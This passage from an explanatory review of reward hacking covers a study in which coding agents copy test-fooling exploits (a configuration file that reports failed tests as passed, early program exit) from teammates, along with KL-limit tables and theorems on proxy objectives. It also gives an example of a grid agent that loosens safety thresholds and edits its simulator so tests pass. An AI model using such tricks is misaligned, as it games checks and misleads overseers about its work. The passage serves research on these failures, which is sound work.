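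The second stage also had its own penalty, which grew with the same β, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a strict first stage from that of a strict second one. The paradox may still be real, but for now the multiplication of limits is a better reason to worry about later stages.

### Exploits that spread from one agent to another

Limiting one agent's training does not limit what it picks up from other agents. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) tested how easily coding agents copy an exploit from a teammate.

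They began by creating two agents that cheat. They trained small open models on about 47,000 synthetic documents that mentioned ways to fool a Python testing program and called these tricks misaligned. They then gave the models ordinary instruction training, followed by 500 steps of reinforcement learning on contest problems, scored by a testing program that could be fooled in those ways. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B mostly learned to add a configuration file that reports failed tests as passed. Gemma-3-12B mostly learned to end the program before any test could fail.

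Fourteen other models without this training then tried 163 new problems. Each was given 3, 5 or 10 programs that a cheating agent had written for other problems, described as the team's earlier passing solutions. A program counted as a hack if it contained a known trick, passed the weak testing program and failed a stricter one. The researchers checked 400 of the programs counted as hacks by hand, and all were hacks. The table shows the share of programs that were hacks for seven of the models.

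| Model | Configuration file, 3 examples | Configuration file, 10 examples | Early exit, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 84.9% | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.1% | 76.5% | 14.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9.2% | 40.9% | 15.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15.1% | 17.4% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.8% | 3.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

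Showing fewer examples helped a lot with Qwen3-235B but very little with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The configuration file spread more easily than the early exit, probably because it looks like ordinary test setup that a team might reuse.

A model with a low rate in this table may still hack under other conditions. When models could revise failed programs for up to eight rounds, GPT-5.5 saw either three or ten examples of the configuration file. With three, it used an exploit in 14.5% of the tasks it had failed at first, and with ten, in 24.9%. Llama-3.3-70B almost never copied an exploit from the code of the two original cheating agents, and it never hacked when it carried out an honest planner's plan. But when the Qwen agent wrote the plan, Llama hacked on 16.0% of problems, and on 40.9% when both could revise their work after feedback.

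Whether an exploit keeps spreading after the original cheat has left depends on how many honest programs circulate with it. Suppose a small share x of the shared programs are hacks. An agent that sees k of them sees a hack with probability of about kx. Let θ be its chance of writing a hack after seeing one, and u its chance of passing without a hack when it has seen none. Among the programs that it passes on, the share of hacks is then about

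(k · θ / u) · x

A rare exploit dies out if k · θ / u is below 1 and spreads if it is above 1. With five examples and θ at 10%, this ratio is 0.6 for an agent that solves 80% of its tasks honestly and 2.5 for one that solves 20%. A smaller model or a tighter step budget could therefore help an exploit spread if it reduces honest successes more than it reduces copying.

Hu and colleagues tested this with chains of six agents, each of which saw only programs from the one before. On the full set of problems, honest programs generally diluted the hacks. But on problems that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved in at most half of its attempts, the early exit became more common along the chain. The agents had started to add comments justifying it, and these grew more persuasive from one agent to the next. The estimated factor was 3.4 with such comments (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) and below 1 without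 them. The hacks declined when the researchers drew about half or more of the candidate programs from a store of correct solutions.

Screening by a reviewer multiplies the factor of 3.4 by the pass rate for hacks divided by the pass rate for other programs. The factor falls below 1 only if hacks pass less than 29% as often as other programs.

The researchers made the cheating agents deliberately, and the study covers three known tricks on contest problems. When they left out either the documents or the reinforcement learning, the other models hacked in at most about 2% of programs. It is unknown how often a real team will contain such an agent. But the agents that copied the exploits had never been optimised against the weak testing program, so limiting their own optimisation against it could not have protected them.

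In separate training runs from the same study, the researchers described the tricks in the instructions and told the models not to use them. Hacking began later and was modestly less common, but all four models still learned to do it.

### Why a safe level says little about the next one

Developers often raise a limit after a period without trouble. To see the risk, take the exploit with a reference probability of 1 in 10,000 again. The cheapest way to raise it to one half, measured in KL divergence, is to scale up every version of the exploit in proportion and scale down everything else in proportion. This costs

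½ · ln(0.5/0.0001) + ½ · ln(0.5/0.9999) ≈ 4.26 − 0.35 ≈ 3.9 nats

A policy that stays below 3.9 nats therefore can't use this exploit half the time, however badly the proxy misjudges it. Ordinary training can exceed that limit, since OpenAI's summarisation runs reached about 10 nats. Even a budget of one nat would let the policy use the exploit about 15% of the time.

With a KL penalty, the change can be abrupt. Suppose the exploit's proxy reward is one point higher than that of every other output, and the others all score the same. The formula for the best penalised policy then gives these results:

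| β | Chance of the exploit | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 0.06 |
| 0.15 | 7% | 0.4 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 5.7 |
| 0.08 | 96% | 8.7 |

At β = 0.25, a developer who inspects 100 outputs has a 58% chance of seeing no exploit. Halving β from 0.2 to 0.1 turns a rare fault into the usual output. Results at the safe settings don't show where this change will happen. This exploit becomes more likely than not at a β of about 0.11, and one that starts at 1 in a billion does so at about 0.05. Both would probably be absent from a small test at 0.25. More capable systems can cross a threshold in the same way, as the traffic networks did when they began to block the on-ramp.

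A developer can use a clean test record to estimate how many more nats of optimisation are safe. If 300 outputs contain no exploit, the developer can be 95% confident that the exploit rate is below 1%. But 1.6 more nats can be enough to raise a 1% rate to 50%. To be equally confident that 3.9 more nats would not raise the rate to 50%, the developer would need about 30,000 clean outputs.

Not every proxy has such a threshold. Gao and colleagues' fitted curves are nearly flat around the peak, so a small overshoot reduces the true reward only slightly. The danger is greatest when a few rare outputs have much higher proxy rewards than everything else. Even then, a fixed limit keeps working against that exploit as long as the reference policy is also fixed.

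### The case for a lasting limit

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes the strongest theoretical case for a permanent limit. It argues that very capable optimisation of almost any fixed objective ends in catastrophe, while the right amount of optimisation gives better results than none.

In this model, the true reward of each outcome lies between −1 and 1. The designer fixes in advance a proxy reward that depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. The agent knows its environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. In one example, an agent maintains an electricity grid's software, and its proxy reward depends on the number of outages and the results of simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them and edits the simulator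 so that the tests still pass.

They define catastrophe using two levels of true reward. The first is the highest average that a policy can achieve if it reflects no knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. For instance, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and does little harm. The second, which they expect to be far lower, is the level a highly capable agent reaches when it pursues a goal unrelated to those wishes. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a chosen threshold between the two.

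Their main theorem says how much information about the true reward the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe:

bits ≥ (1/a) · [ v · log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w)) ]

Here v is the safety threshold, and w is the average true reward under an unrelated goal plus half its standard deviation. Each outcome has an average chance, across possible environments, of being achieved by a capable agent that aims for it, and a is the highest of these averages.

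The factor 1/a arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible. Marklund and colleagues explain this with a simple case in which outcomes fall into 1/a groups and only one group will turn out to be reachable. In most groups, the outcome with the highest proxy score has to be safe, since any group could be the reachable one. Knowing what is safe in one group doesn't help identify what is safe in the others, so the designer has to supply this information for each group separately.

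The bound depends on quantities that nobody has measured. If v is 0.5 and w is 0.01, the bracket equals 2.3 bits. With a at one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues expect a far larger requirement, because describing one outcome in full might take terabytes and a safe plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But the bracket depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long it takes to describe one in full. It reaches a terabyte only if w is around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. w could be that small if nearly every possible stream of data is junk, but that is a strong assumption.

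The case for a limit comes from a second theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However few bits the designer can supply, there is a proxy containing no more than that, and a strength of optimisation above zero, that together beat the best uninformed policy. The theorem requires only that some of the equally promising starting policies sometimes turn out better than others. The proof goes as follows:

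1. Build a proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number η and adding independent noise. A smaller η means that the proxy contains less information.
2. Start with an equal chance of each of the best uninformed policies, and optimise the proxy with a KL penalty. At first, each policy's probability grows in proportion to how far its proxy reward is above the average.
3. True reward therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy and true reward across the starting policies.
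4. The noise averages out, which leaves η times the variance of true reward among those policies. This is positive, so a small enough amount of optimisation must help.

The same calculation applies to other proxies. A little optimisation helps on average whenever the proxy and the true reward have a positive covariance across the starting policies, which is close to the condition that Laidlaw and colleagues use. But the theorem does not give a safe level of optimisation for any real system, and the gain may be tiny. The paper's abstract claims "valuable outcomes", but the theorem proves only an improvement on the starting point. Neither theorem describes what happens between very weak and perfect optimisation, where developers have to set their limits.

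The catastrophe theorem also assumes that people's opinion of one outcome can't be used to predict their opinion of any other. A second version allows perfect generalisation within groups of similar outcomes and none between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this changes little, because a group may be no easier to reach than a single outcome in it. That seems doubtful for broad groups. If "the grid runs normally" were one group, and a capable agent could achieve it in half of all possible environments, the requirement in the example would fall from 2.3 million bits to about 5.

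The theorem also does not cover a designer who keeps correcting the proxy while the agent works. Marklund and colleagues suggest such correction as a way to reduce the risk without giving up capability. They also point out that many deployed systems have stopped learning and do not explicitly optimise an objective, so the paper leaves open when such systems are safe.

The most direct criticism of the paper so far seems to come from the same three researchers. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) call the unrelated-goal standard from an early version of the first paper "problematic" because it defines catastrophe by what an agent with an arbitrary goal would do, which is not obvious. They now compare performance with what would happen if nobody deployed the agent, and with a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want. In a small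 grid example, these two baselines are worth about 7.8 and 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 has undone half of the existing benefit.

The new definition also highlights the original theorem's assumption that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable. The follow-up points out that the present state of the world carries information about what people want, because people have spent a long time improving it. If an agent can leave many of those improvements in place, good outcomes may be easier to reach than the theorem assumes.
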